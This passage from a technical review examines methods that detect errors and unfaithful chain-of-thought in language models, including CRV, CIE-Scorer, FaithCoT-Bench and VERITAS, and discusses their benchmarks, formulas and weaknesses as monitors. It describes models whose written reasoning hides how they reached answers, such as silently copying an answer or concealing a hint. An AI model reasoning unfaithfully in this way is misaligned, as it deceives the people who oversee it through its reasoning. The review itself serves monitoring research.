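| Best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

Of the six transfers, only the one from arithmetic to Boolean expressions beat the best baseline. Two scored below 50, meaning they tended to rank correct steps as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones. The transfer from arithmetic to GSM8K is the most surprising failure, since GSM8K solutions consist largely of arithmetic. It may have failed because many mistakes on word problems come from choosing the wrong number or operation rather than from miscalculating.

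Training on all three sets restored most of the performance on arithmetic and all of it on GSM8K, but the Boolean score was still more than ten points lower than with Boolean training alone. One classifier can therefore learn several kinds of error together, though this result doesn't show that the kinds share a signature, because the combined training data included examples from every set in the test. On Anthropic's question, the evidence so far supports signatures that hold across many prompts of one type in one model. A monitor would probably need new labelled examples for a new type of problem.

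### Correcting a step by silencing a feature

The classifier finds correlations, so the researchers also tried changing the features that seemed to cause an error. The model had to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). It correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98, and added 7 to get 105. The correct answer is 147, because the addition 14 + 7 = 21 has to come before the multiplication.

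CRV flagged the second step. The classifier's most important statistics indicated an unusually high activation in a late layer, and in the graph the researchers found a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the mistake and held that feature at zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached 147.

This is good evidence that the feature contributed to this mistake, but it explains less about why the model made it. A feature in the last layer acts just before the output, so silencing it may only have made the word "Multiply" less likely, and addition was the only other operation left. The cause of the early multiplication, such as a misreading of the brackets, would be further back in the graph.

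In a second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It computed 41, then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got the correct answer, −41. These two successes show that this kind of repair can work, but not how often. A stronger test would apply the same procedure to hundreds of flagged steps, compare the results with those from changing other equally active features, and count how many correct steps the procedure makes wrong.

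### Why a wrong step can be faithful

Like the leap-year rationale, the early multiplication is wrong but probably faithful. The model wrote that it was multiplying 7 by 14, and the active multiplication feature suggests that it was.

Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is the opposite case, correct but unfaithful. Its lines would count as correct under CRV's labelling rules, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn to classify them as correct.

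CRV also never compares the graph with the text, because its classifier receives only the graph statistics, which leave out what each feature represents. A graph in which the written 60 and 42 feed an addition could produce much the same statistics as one in which the model copied 102 from an answer key. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier also can't check whether an addition feature is responding to the right numbers.

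A graph is more useful for judging faithfulness if it shows where the influence comes from. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a model's wrong answer to a competition maths problem. Most of the influence on that answer came from the marker at the beginning of the text, and very little came from the written reasoning. This suggests that the reasoning did little to produce the answer, whether or not its steps were sound.

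Human labels give an idea of how often correctness and faithfulness diverge. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, analysed 1,303 chains from four models that annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

If someone used a perfect detector of wrong answers to find unfaithful chains, it would flag 514 chains, more than half of them faithful. It would also miss 107 of the 340 unfaithful chains. These may be the most worrying, because their answers are correct and give readers no reason to check the reasoning.

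An error detector can still appear to detect unfaithfulness. On a subset of these chains, Angdembay and colleagues found that they could predict unfaithfulness with an AUROC of about 70 just from whether the answer was wrong. This matched or beat every purpose-built metric they tested, and only an AI judge that read the chain did better. They therefore recommend testing detectors separately on right and wrong answers. It is uncertain how much wrong answers and unfaithfulness overlap, because the annotators could probably see whether each answer was correct, which may have influenced their judgment of the reasoning.

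Some evidence suggests that a model's internal activity can separate honest errors from unfaithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that CRV used. The classifier reached an AUROC of 67 on chains with wrong answers but did no better than chance on chains with right answers. A detector of unfaithfulness may therefore transfer poorly, as CRV does, even between right and wrong answers to the same kinds of question. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* tries to supply the comparison that CRV lacks by measuring how far the graphs differ from a separate representation of the written reasoning.

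### Answers based on retrieved text

The word "faithful" is also confusing because it has a different meaning in work on *retrieval-augmented generation*, where software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. There, a faithful answer is usually one that the retrieved text supports, even if the model misdescribes how it reached that answer.

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a graph classifier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, though they present it as a detector of unfaithful answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered questions that require facts from several passages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether each answer was correct. A correct answer that Llama remembered from training would therefore count as faithful even if the passages didn't support it. The study is best read alongside CRV, as another attempt to recognise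 errors.

For each of three question sets, Guo and colleagues built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers. They started from transcoder features but then combined the features at each token, so the nodes no longer stand for separate concepts. They compared the graphs on six measures:

| Measure | In graphs of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Longest path through the graph | Longer |
| Average number of edges per node | Higher |
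| Share of possible edges that exist | Higher |
| Groups of three nodes with no edges among them | Fewer |
| Groups of three in which two nodes feed the third | More |
| Importance of the most central node | Lower |

Correct answers came from deeper and better connected graphs, in which no single node dominated. They also involved more activity in the middle layers, while wrong answers relied more on the early ones. Guo and colleagues interpret the wrong answers as the model matching surface features of the retrieved text without fully working out the question. They found similar differences in Qwen 3 8B. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports average differences in graph structure between 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers about images. However, differences between averages don't show how well a program could classify a single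 answer.

Guo and colleagues did test classification. Their detector, a neural network that reads the whole graph, was 11.53% more accurate on average than asking the model whether its own answer was correct, which is a fairly weak comparison. The test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise where errors are rare. Harder questions may also produce both more errors and different graphs. Comparing the detector with simple measures such as answer length would help rule this out.

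Guo and colleagues tested their intervention on 667 questions, far more cases than the two repairs in the CRV study. Each question came with a mix of useful and distracting passages. In the early layers, they strengthened attention among the question's words and weakened attention to the retrieved passages. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This supports their view that some errors come from too little attention to the question. But they made all three changes together and compared the result only with the unmodified model, so the gain doesn't show which change helped or whether the shape of the graph contributed.

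## Scoring a whole chain for mismatch

CRV evaluates one step at a time, and its classifier's input doesn't include the content of the step. CIE-Scorer, the method in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, is meant to address both problems. It represents a whole chain of thought as two graphs, one meant to capture the model's computation and the other its written reasoning, and uses the distance between them as a measure of unfaithfulness. Training such a measure requires chains that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful.

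### How people labelled the chains

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), some of whom later developed CIE-Scorer, published a set of such labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*. They took 100 questions each from LogiQA (which they spell LogicQA), TruthfulQA and AQuA, and added the biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which they call HLE-Bio. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a chain of thought for each question. The published breakdown covers 1,183 chains, 389 of them labeled unfaithful.

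Two experts on language-model reasoning read each question, chain and answer. They first labelled the chains separately, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure. Finally, they checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they still couldn't settle. Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 81.0 to 97.2 across the datasets, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is perfect. That is high, but the experts had already discussed the hard cases, so readers working alone would probably agree less often.

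The annotators classified about 42% of the unfaithful chains as post-hoc reasoning and the other 58% as *spurious reasoning chains*, whose steps look coherent but don't really connect to the question or the answer. Each type has four more specific signs. The most common were skipping an essential step and giving detailed support only to the chosen option.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning directly, so they use these signs in the text as a substitute and leave to future work whether the signs match the computation. Two of their examples show how uncertain the substitute can be. Asked what "coma" originally stood for, the model traced the word to a Greek term for deep sleep, concluded that it had never stood for anything, and chose the correct option. The annotators marked this chain unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation,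 although the reversal is hard to find. In the other, the model argued at length that the Irish are an ethnic group where people love dancing. The recorded reason for the label is "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". That may be right, but the text alone can't establish when the network settled on its answer.

The benchmark's labels have also changed since its original paper. The 1,303 chains that Angdembay and colleagues analysed come from a later release, in which 107 unfaithful chains have correct answers, compared with 185 in the original paper. The share of unfaithful chains that have wrong answers rose from 52% to 69%.

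### Tracing a few tokens in each sentence

CIE-Scorer builds a small attribution graph for every sentence of a chain, and begins by choosing which tokens to include. It first computes the entropy of the model's prediction at each token:

H = −Σ over j of p(j) log p(j)

Here p(j) is the probability of token j in the vocabulary. Entropy is high where the model was unsure what to write. CIE-Scorer drops the tokens with the lowest entropy in the sentence and tests the others by replacement. It swaps a token for an alternative, has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures two changes:

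necessity = λ × (1 − cos(original, altered)) + (1 − λ) × KL(next predictions after original ‖ after altered)

The first term compares the meanings of the two sentences, using vectors from a separate text encoder. The second is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for what follows each sentence. After rescaling necessity and entropy to run from 0 to 1, CIE-Scorer combines them:

importance = necessity × (1 + β × entropy)

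The constants λ and β are both 0.5 or close to it. With β = 0.5, a token with necessity 0.8 and entropy 0.2 scores 0.88. A filler word with necessity 0.1 and maximum entropy scores only 0.15, so uncertainty alone can't make a token important.

The order of these steps creates a problem for checking written claims. After writing "60 plus 42 is", the model may be almost certain that the next token is "102". The entropy there would be close to zero, so the first filter could remove the token whose graph would best test the sentence. How often this happens depends on how many tokens the filter removes.

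The method keeps the highest-scoring tokens and traces back from the last of them, using the transcoders that the CRV researchers released for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. As written, the tracing formula takes only the question and the current sentence as input. If the graph is built this way, it doesn't describe the run in which the model wrote the sentence, because the input to that run also included the earlier steps.

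A *graph neural network* then compresses each graph into a list of numbers, usually 256. Each layer updates every node's numbers using those of its neighbours, and the network then combines all the nodes' numbers into one list. A classifier can easily use this list, but nobody can read a feature or a path back out of it.

### Two graphs of the same chain

The compressed lists become the nodes of the *internal* sentence graph, one per sentence. For the *external* graph, CIE-Scorer averages the model's layer-15 hidden states over each sentence's tokens. It then passes each average through a small trained network, called an adaptor, so that both graphs use vectors of the same length.

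The same rule supplies the arrows in both graphs. For a sentence i and a later sentence j,

A(i, j) = [1 if j comes directly after i] + c × max(0, cos(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors for the two sentences and c is a constant. The software then scales the arrows leaving each sentence so that they add up to 1. The developers describe the arrows of the internal graph as information flow, but this rule draws them from the order of the sentences and from the similarity between two compressed graphs. No one has traced whether the model used sentence 2 when it wrote sentence 5.

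To compare the graphs, CIE-Scorer uses the *Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance*, which Vayer, Chapel and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs*, introduced. Earlier distances of this family compared either the contents of the nodes or the relations among them, and the fused version compares both. Imagine each graph as an equal amount of sand at every node. The method looks for the cheapest way of moving the sand from one graph to the other:

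FGW = min over π of Σ over i, j, k, l of [α (A₁(i, j) − A₂(k, l))² + (1 − α) ‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖²] π(i, k) π(j, l)

X₁(i) is the vector at node i of the first graph, A₁(i, j) is the arrow from i to j, and X₂ and A₂ are their counterparts in the second graph. π(i, k) is the amount of sand the plan moves from node i of the first graph to node k of the second. The constant α sets the relative weight of arrows and vectors, and CIE-Scorer sets it to 0.4 or 0.5.

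Take a chain of two sentences and suppose that one number describes each. The external graph has the values 1 and 3, with an arrow of 1.4, and the internal graph has 1 and 2, with an arrow of 1.0. (This leaves out the scaling, which would set both arrows to 1.) Each sentence holds half the sand. If each sentence goes to its own counterpart, the vectors cost

½ × (1 − 1)² + ½ × (3 − 2)² = 0.5

and the arrows cost

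½ × ½ × (1.4 − 1.0)² = 0.04

With α = 0.5, the total is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.27. Pairing the first sentence with the second and vice versa would give a total of 1.62. No mixture of the two plans gives a total below 0.27, so that is the distance.

Because the plan can be chosen freely, a sentence that doesn't match its own computation can still get a low score if it matches the computation for another sentence. Suppose the internal values were 3 and 1, so that each sentence's graph resembled the other sentence. Keeping the sentences in order would give 2.02, but crossing them would give 0.37, so the score would be 0.37. The arrows make such crossings less likely but don't rule them out.

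### What training does to the distance

A distance between two untrained sets of vectors would mean very little. The developers train the graph neural network and the adaptor on the human labels, with the loss

loss = (1 − y) × s + y × max(0, m − s)

where s is the distance, y is 1 for an unfaithful chain and 0 for a faithful one, and m is a chosen margin. With m = 1, the toy chain would have a loss of 0.27 if the annotators had called it faithful and 0.73 if they had called it unfaithful. Training would pull its two graphs together in the first case and push them apart in the second. For a new chain, CIE-Scorer predicts "unfaithful" if the distance is above a threshold chosen on separate validation data.

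### Scores on the four datasets

The developers tested CIE-Scorer on chains written by Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives accuracy and then F1, which combines the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the method flags. The first two methods are text-editing tests. The CRV column gives results for the earlier classifier, which uses graph statistics, after it was retrained to predict faithfulness.

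| | Adding mistakes | Removing steps | AI judge | CRV | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 57.5 / 47.9 | 51.7 / 27.6 | 52.9 / 59.4 | Out of memory | 69.0 / 60.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.1 / 60.7 | 36.7 / 50.4 | 61.1 / 67.3 | 68.0 / 66.7 | 78.0 / 71.5 |
| AQuA | 71.6 / 66.7 | 72.4 / 46.2 | 73.7 / 70.3 | 63.0 / 62.8 | 77.0 / 72.8 |
| HLE-Bio | 46.4 / 51.6 | 39.3 / 37.0 | 70.2 / 69.2 | Out of memory | 78.0 / 79.7 |

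CIE-Scorer has the best scores in the table on every dataset, but the table omits an AI judge that did better on some measures. Shen and colleagues had tested two AI judges on the same benchmark. One looked for errors in individual steps, and its scores match those of the judge in the table. The other assessed whether the chain as a whole was faithful. On Llama's LogiQA chains, this second judge reached an accuracy of 73.6 and an F1 of 77.7, both well above CIE-Scorer's. On AQuA, its accuracy was higher than CIE-Scorer's (82.0) but its F1 was lower (67.8). Its F1 was slightly lower than CIE-Scorer's on TruthfulQA (69.7) and nearly equal on HLE-Bio (79.2). The benchmark paper also reports an accuracy of 81.6 on AQuA for the adding-mistakes test, where the table has 71.6. The higher figure would put that test ahead of CIE-Scorer on AQuA accuracy.

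The text-editing tests are also weak baselines on these labels, so beating them is not strong evidence for a method. Angdembay and colleagues found that the benchmark's step-removal score had an AUROC of 34.9, well below chance, which means it tends to rank chains in the wrong order. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can still reach the answer after losing a step, which makes its chain appear not to matter. Removing a step more easily disrupts a justification tied closely to one fixed answer, so that chain appears to matter more.

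A stronger baseline is to flag every chain with a wrong answer. This gives 70% accuracy and an F1 of 55 on the later release's counts for all four models combined. CIE-Scorer does better on average, but the comparison is loose because its results cover only Llama's chains. Those results aren't reported separately for right and wrong answers, so some of its success may come from recognising errors.

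Small samples make all these gaps uncertain. The later release has only 307 labelled chains from Llama, about 40 of them in HLE-Bio. The developers split their chains among training, validation and testing but did not report the size of each part. Even if they had tested on all 40 HLE-Bio chains, an accuracy of 78% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

The efficiency gains over CRV are easier to accept. Selecting which tokens to trace cut their number by 62% to 69% and peak memory by 48% to 55%. Running time fell by 68% on TruthfulQA and 47% on AQuA, the two datasets that CRV could handle.

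### What the ablations leave untested

The developers also removed parts of the method one at a time. In their table of these results, the columns for AQuA and HLE-Bio appear to have swapped labels, but averages over the four datasets are not affected:

| Version | Average accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| Tokens chosen by entropy only | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| Tokens chosen by replacement only | 69.0 | 62.3 |
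| No arrows between neighbouring sentences | 70.5 | 62.0 |
| No arrows for similarity | 70.3 | 64.3 |
| No graph neural network | 65.5 | 61.4 |

Every part of the scoring method seems to help. Choosing tokens well matters about as much as encoding the graphs well, and the replacement test helps more than entropy does.

The list doesn't include a version with only one side. If a classifier trained on the layer-15 states alone did as well as the full method, the attribution graphs would be unnecessary, and if one trained on the internal graphs alone did as well, the comparison would be unnecessary. CRV comes closest to using the internal graphs alone, but it summarises its graphs much more crudely. Another check would be to pair each chain with the internal graphs of a different chain that has the same number of sentences, then retrain. If the method compares a chain with its own computation,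 it should perform much worse after this change.

### Does it compare the text with the computation?

CIE-Scorer's developers present the distance as a mismatch between displayed reasoning and internal computation. Several features of the design make that hard to accept.

The external side consists of hidden states from layer 15, about halfway through a 32-layer model, rather than text. These states depend on everything the network has computed by then, including things it never writes down. In the multiplication example, a model that copied 102 from an answer key while writing out an addition might well represent the copying at layer 15. The method would then compare two partial views of the same computation, and both might contain the copying. Sentence vectors from a separate model that had read only the chain would be a cleaner stand-in for the text.

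Training on labels weakens the interpretation further. Both networks can adjust in whatever way best separates the two groups of chains, so a large distance means roughly that a chain is similar to those annotators called unfaithful. The same training could produce a distance that is large for chains about biology, and that would not be evidence of a conflict between biology and computation.

The most serious problem is that the labels include only mismatches a careful reader could suspect from the text. Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 was tidy and correct, and so was the line giving a cosine of 0.8. Annotators who read only the text would probably have marked both as faithful, though attribution graphs showed that neither was. A detector that caught such cases would lose points on this benchmark, so a high score can't establish that a method finds the mismatches that require looking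 inside the model.

Some evidence suggests that the labels also track something internal. Angdembay and colleagues took questions that Llama had answered wrongly and asked them again while suggesting the correct answer. They kept 185 chains in which the model switched to the suggestion without mentioning it, so the label came from the experiment rather than a reader's impression. They trained a simple classifier on hidden states to tell these chains from ordinary ones, then tested whether it could predict the human labels on chains with wrong answers. Its AUROC averaged 61.6 across layers and reached 69.4 at the best one. A classifier trained on the text of the same chains did no better than chance. So in Llama, the human labels seem to share some internal signal with reasoning that conceals a hint. The signal is weak, and the same test with mathematics questions found none in Qwen 2.5 7B.

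The same experiments give a reason to be cautious about manufacturing training data. Chains that a model wrote when told to justify a given answer were easy to recognise from its hidden states, but a classifier trained on them did not transfer to the human labels at all.

The developers never intervene on the model to check a verdict. For a flagged chain, they could look for an undisclosed cause in the original attribution graphs, alter its features, and see whether the answer changes as predicted. We would learn more about faithfulness from doing this for fifty flagged and fifty unflagged chains than from raising accuracy by a few more points.

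Small graphs built from a few tokens per sentence, together with hidden states, can predict human judgments of a chain better than CRV's statistics can, and with much less computation. These predictions could help a researcher choose which chains to examine by hand.

### Types of mismatch and new subjects

Splitting the distance into its two terms gives the most interesting support for the developers' reading. Post-hoc reasoning correlated more with differences between the sentence vectors (0.58) than between the arrows (0.22). Spurious chains showed the opposite pattern, with 0.24 for the vectors and 0.61 for the arrows. Training used only the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful", so it didn't directly teach the method to tell the two types apart.

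The developers explain that the content of a post-hoc step lacks support in the computation, while a spurious chain breaks the dependencies between steps. Sentence similarity could also be the explanation. Annotators called a chain spurious when it skipped a step or changed direction abruptly, and such a jump makes neighbouring sentences less alike. The arrows depend on this similarity, so the jump would show up in the external graph alone, whatever the model was computing.

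To test transfer, the developers trained a detector on one dataset, tested it on another, and divided its score by that of a detector trained on the test dataset. For F1, the ratio was 0.905 from TruthfulQA to LogiQA and 0.825 from HLE-Bio to TruthfulQA. From HLE-Bio to LogiQA it was 1.036, so the detector trained on biology chains scored slightly higher on logic than the one trained on logic chains. Small samples are a more likely explanation than a deep connection between the subjects. Most ratios involving AQuA were below 0.5. CRV also transferred badly between arithmetic and word problems, so mathematical chains may need their own detector.

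In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) found that this fragility is widespread. They tested six families of faithfulness detector on about 15,000 chains, and all the existing ones lost at least 15 points of AUROC when the subject, model or language changed. Yet more than 80% of the instability in the verdicts came from random seeds, and averaging a detector over four seeds removed most of it. CIE-Scorer's results give one number per dataset with no spread across repeated runs, so we can't tell how much its verdicts on individual chains depend on the seed.

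### Following words through the layers

If the attribution graphs add little to the hidden states, a researcher could skip them. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, do this with a method called VERITAS. It relies on the *Jacobian lens*, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 to translate the hidden state at any layer into words. For each layer ℓ, the lens has a matrix J(ℓ) that records how a small change in the hidden state there affects the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over ordinary text. The readout is

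words at layer ℓ = softmax(U × norm(J(ℓ) h))

where h is the hidden state, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and U is the matrix it uses to produce logits. Every word in the vocabulary thus gets a direction in every layer, and a researcher can measure how closely a hidden state lines up with it.

VERITAS divides a chain into five equal phases and averages the hidden states in each, which gives a grid of layers by phases. Wang and colleagues took questions that had both a faithful and an unfaithful chain and computed the average difference between the two chains' hidden states at every cell of the grid. They kept the words whose directions best matched that difference. For a new chain, VERITAS records which of these words are strong, where in the grid they are strong, and how their strength changes from one cell to the next. A logistic regression uses this record to predict whether the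 chain is faithful.

The researchers used two benchmarks, FaithCoT-Bench and BonaFide. BonaFide's 1,016 chains all end in a wrong answer suggested by a hint, and a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 50. It also includes, for comparison, a classifier trained on the hidden state at the last token of the chain.

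| | BonaFide | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA | HLE-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS, Qwen 3 4B | 85.2 | 76.5 | 71.9 | 76.8 | 64.1 |
| Last token, Qwen 3 4B | 81.9 | 73.0 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 51.7 |
| VERITAS, Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| Last token, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.0 | 67.7 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 55.8 |

Following the hidden states through the whole chain clearly works better than reading them once at the end. The scores are somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues tried several combinations of measurements and reported the one with the highest balanced accuracy. The AI judges they compared with VERITAS were also small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which on average did little or no better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Angdembay and colleagues used, reached an AUROC of 78.2 on FaithCoT-Bench from the text alone, compared with an average of about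 76.5 for VERITAS with Qwen on the same four datasets.

The readouts are in plain words, unlike the output of CIE-Scorer's graph network. With Qwen on BonaFide, the selected words were strongest around layers 22 and 23 in faithful chains and near layer 17 in unfaithful ones. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were stronger in the faithful chains. On FaithCoT-Bench, the words associated with unfaithful chains shifted early from the content of the question to explaining and reporting.

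In most cases, the hidden states don't come from the model that wrote the chain. Ten models wrote the BonaFide chains and four wrote those in FaithCoT-Bench, and Wang and colleagues ran the finished text through Qwen or Llama to get the states. A model that only reads a chain has no access to how another model produced it, so whatever VERITAS detects in those chains must be present in the question and the chain, even if Qwen's hidden states make it easier to extract. For those chains, the results don't show that the model that wrote the chain lost touch with the problem while composing a justification. The method may be good at identifying suspicious text, but it hasn't been shown to expose the hidden computation of the model that wrote it.

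VERITAS transferred between subjects better than most detectors. With the words and the classifier both frozen, it kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy on the other FaithCoT-Bench datasets. These percentages overstate how well it transferred, because guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. If the score falls from about 72% to 64%, it retains 89% of its original value, but its margin over guessing shrinks by more than a third.

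Hidden states are more informative about faithfulness when they come from the model that wrote the chain. Angdembay and colleagues scored Llama's own chains with wrong answers in two ways, using GPT-4o-mini as a judge and a simple classifier on Llama's hidden states, and found almost no correlation between the scores. The judge had an AUROC of 59.9, the classifier 65.6, and the average of their scores 69.9. The gain from averaging is uncertain because there were only 144 chains, but it suggests that the hidden states contain information that this judge did not get from the text.

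### Moving features between runs

None of these detectors changes anything in the model. In the Pythia experiment described earlier, the researchers did change the model's computation by moving features from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. But that experiment doesn't supply the causal evidence that CIE-Scorer lacks, because its details make it a test of something else.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein describe a run as "with chain of thought" if its prompt contains three worked examples before the problem. They recorded the second layer's residual stream at the last input token and converted it into features with a sparse autoencoder. The experiment measures how worked examples in a prompt change the model's state. It can't test whether written reasoning matches the computation, because the model had not yet written any reasoning of its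 own at that point.

Chen and colleagues ranked features by how much their activation differed between the two kinds of run and moved the top ones, then repeated the experiment with randomly chosen features. In Pythia-2.8B, the random features often worked better. In one comparison, the log-probability of the correct answer rose by 1.2 with the top-ranked features and by 4.3 with the random ones. They conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features.

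If the swap matched features by number, it may have replaced some with unrelated ones, because each kind of prompt had its own autoencoder and two autoencoders need not number their features alike. Choosing features at random would then have been no less justified than choosing them by rank. Using one autoencoder for both kinds of prompt would settle the question. To test faithfulness, the method would also have to move features one step at a time, at the positions of a chain that the model had written itself.
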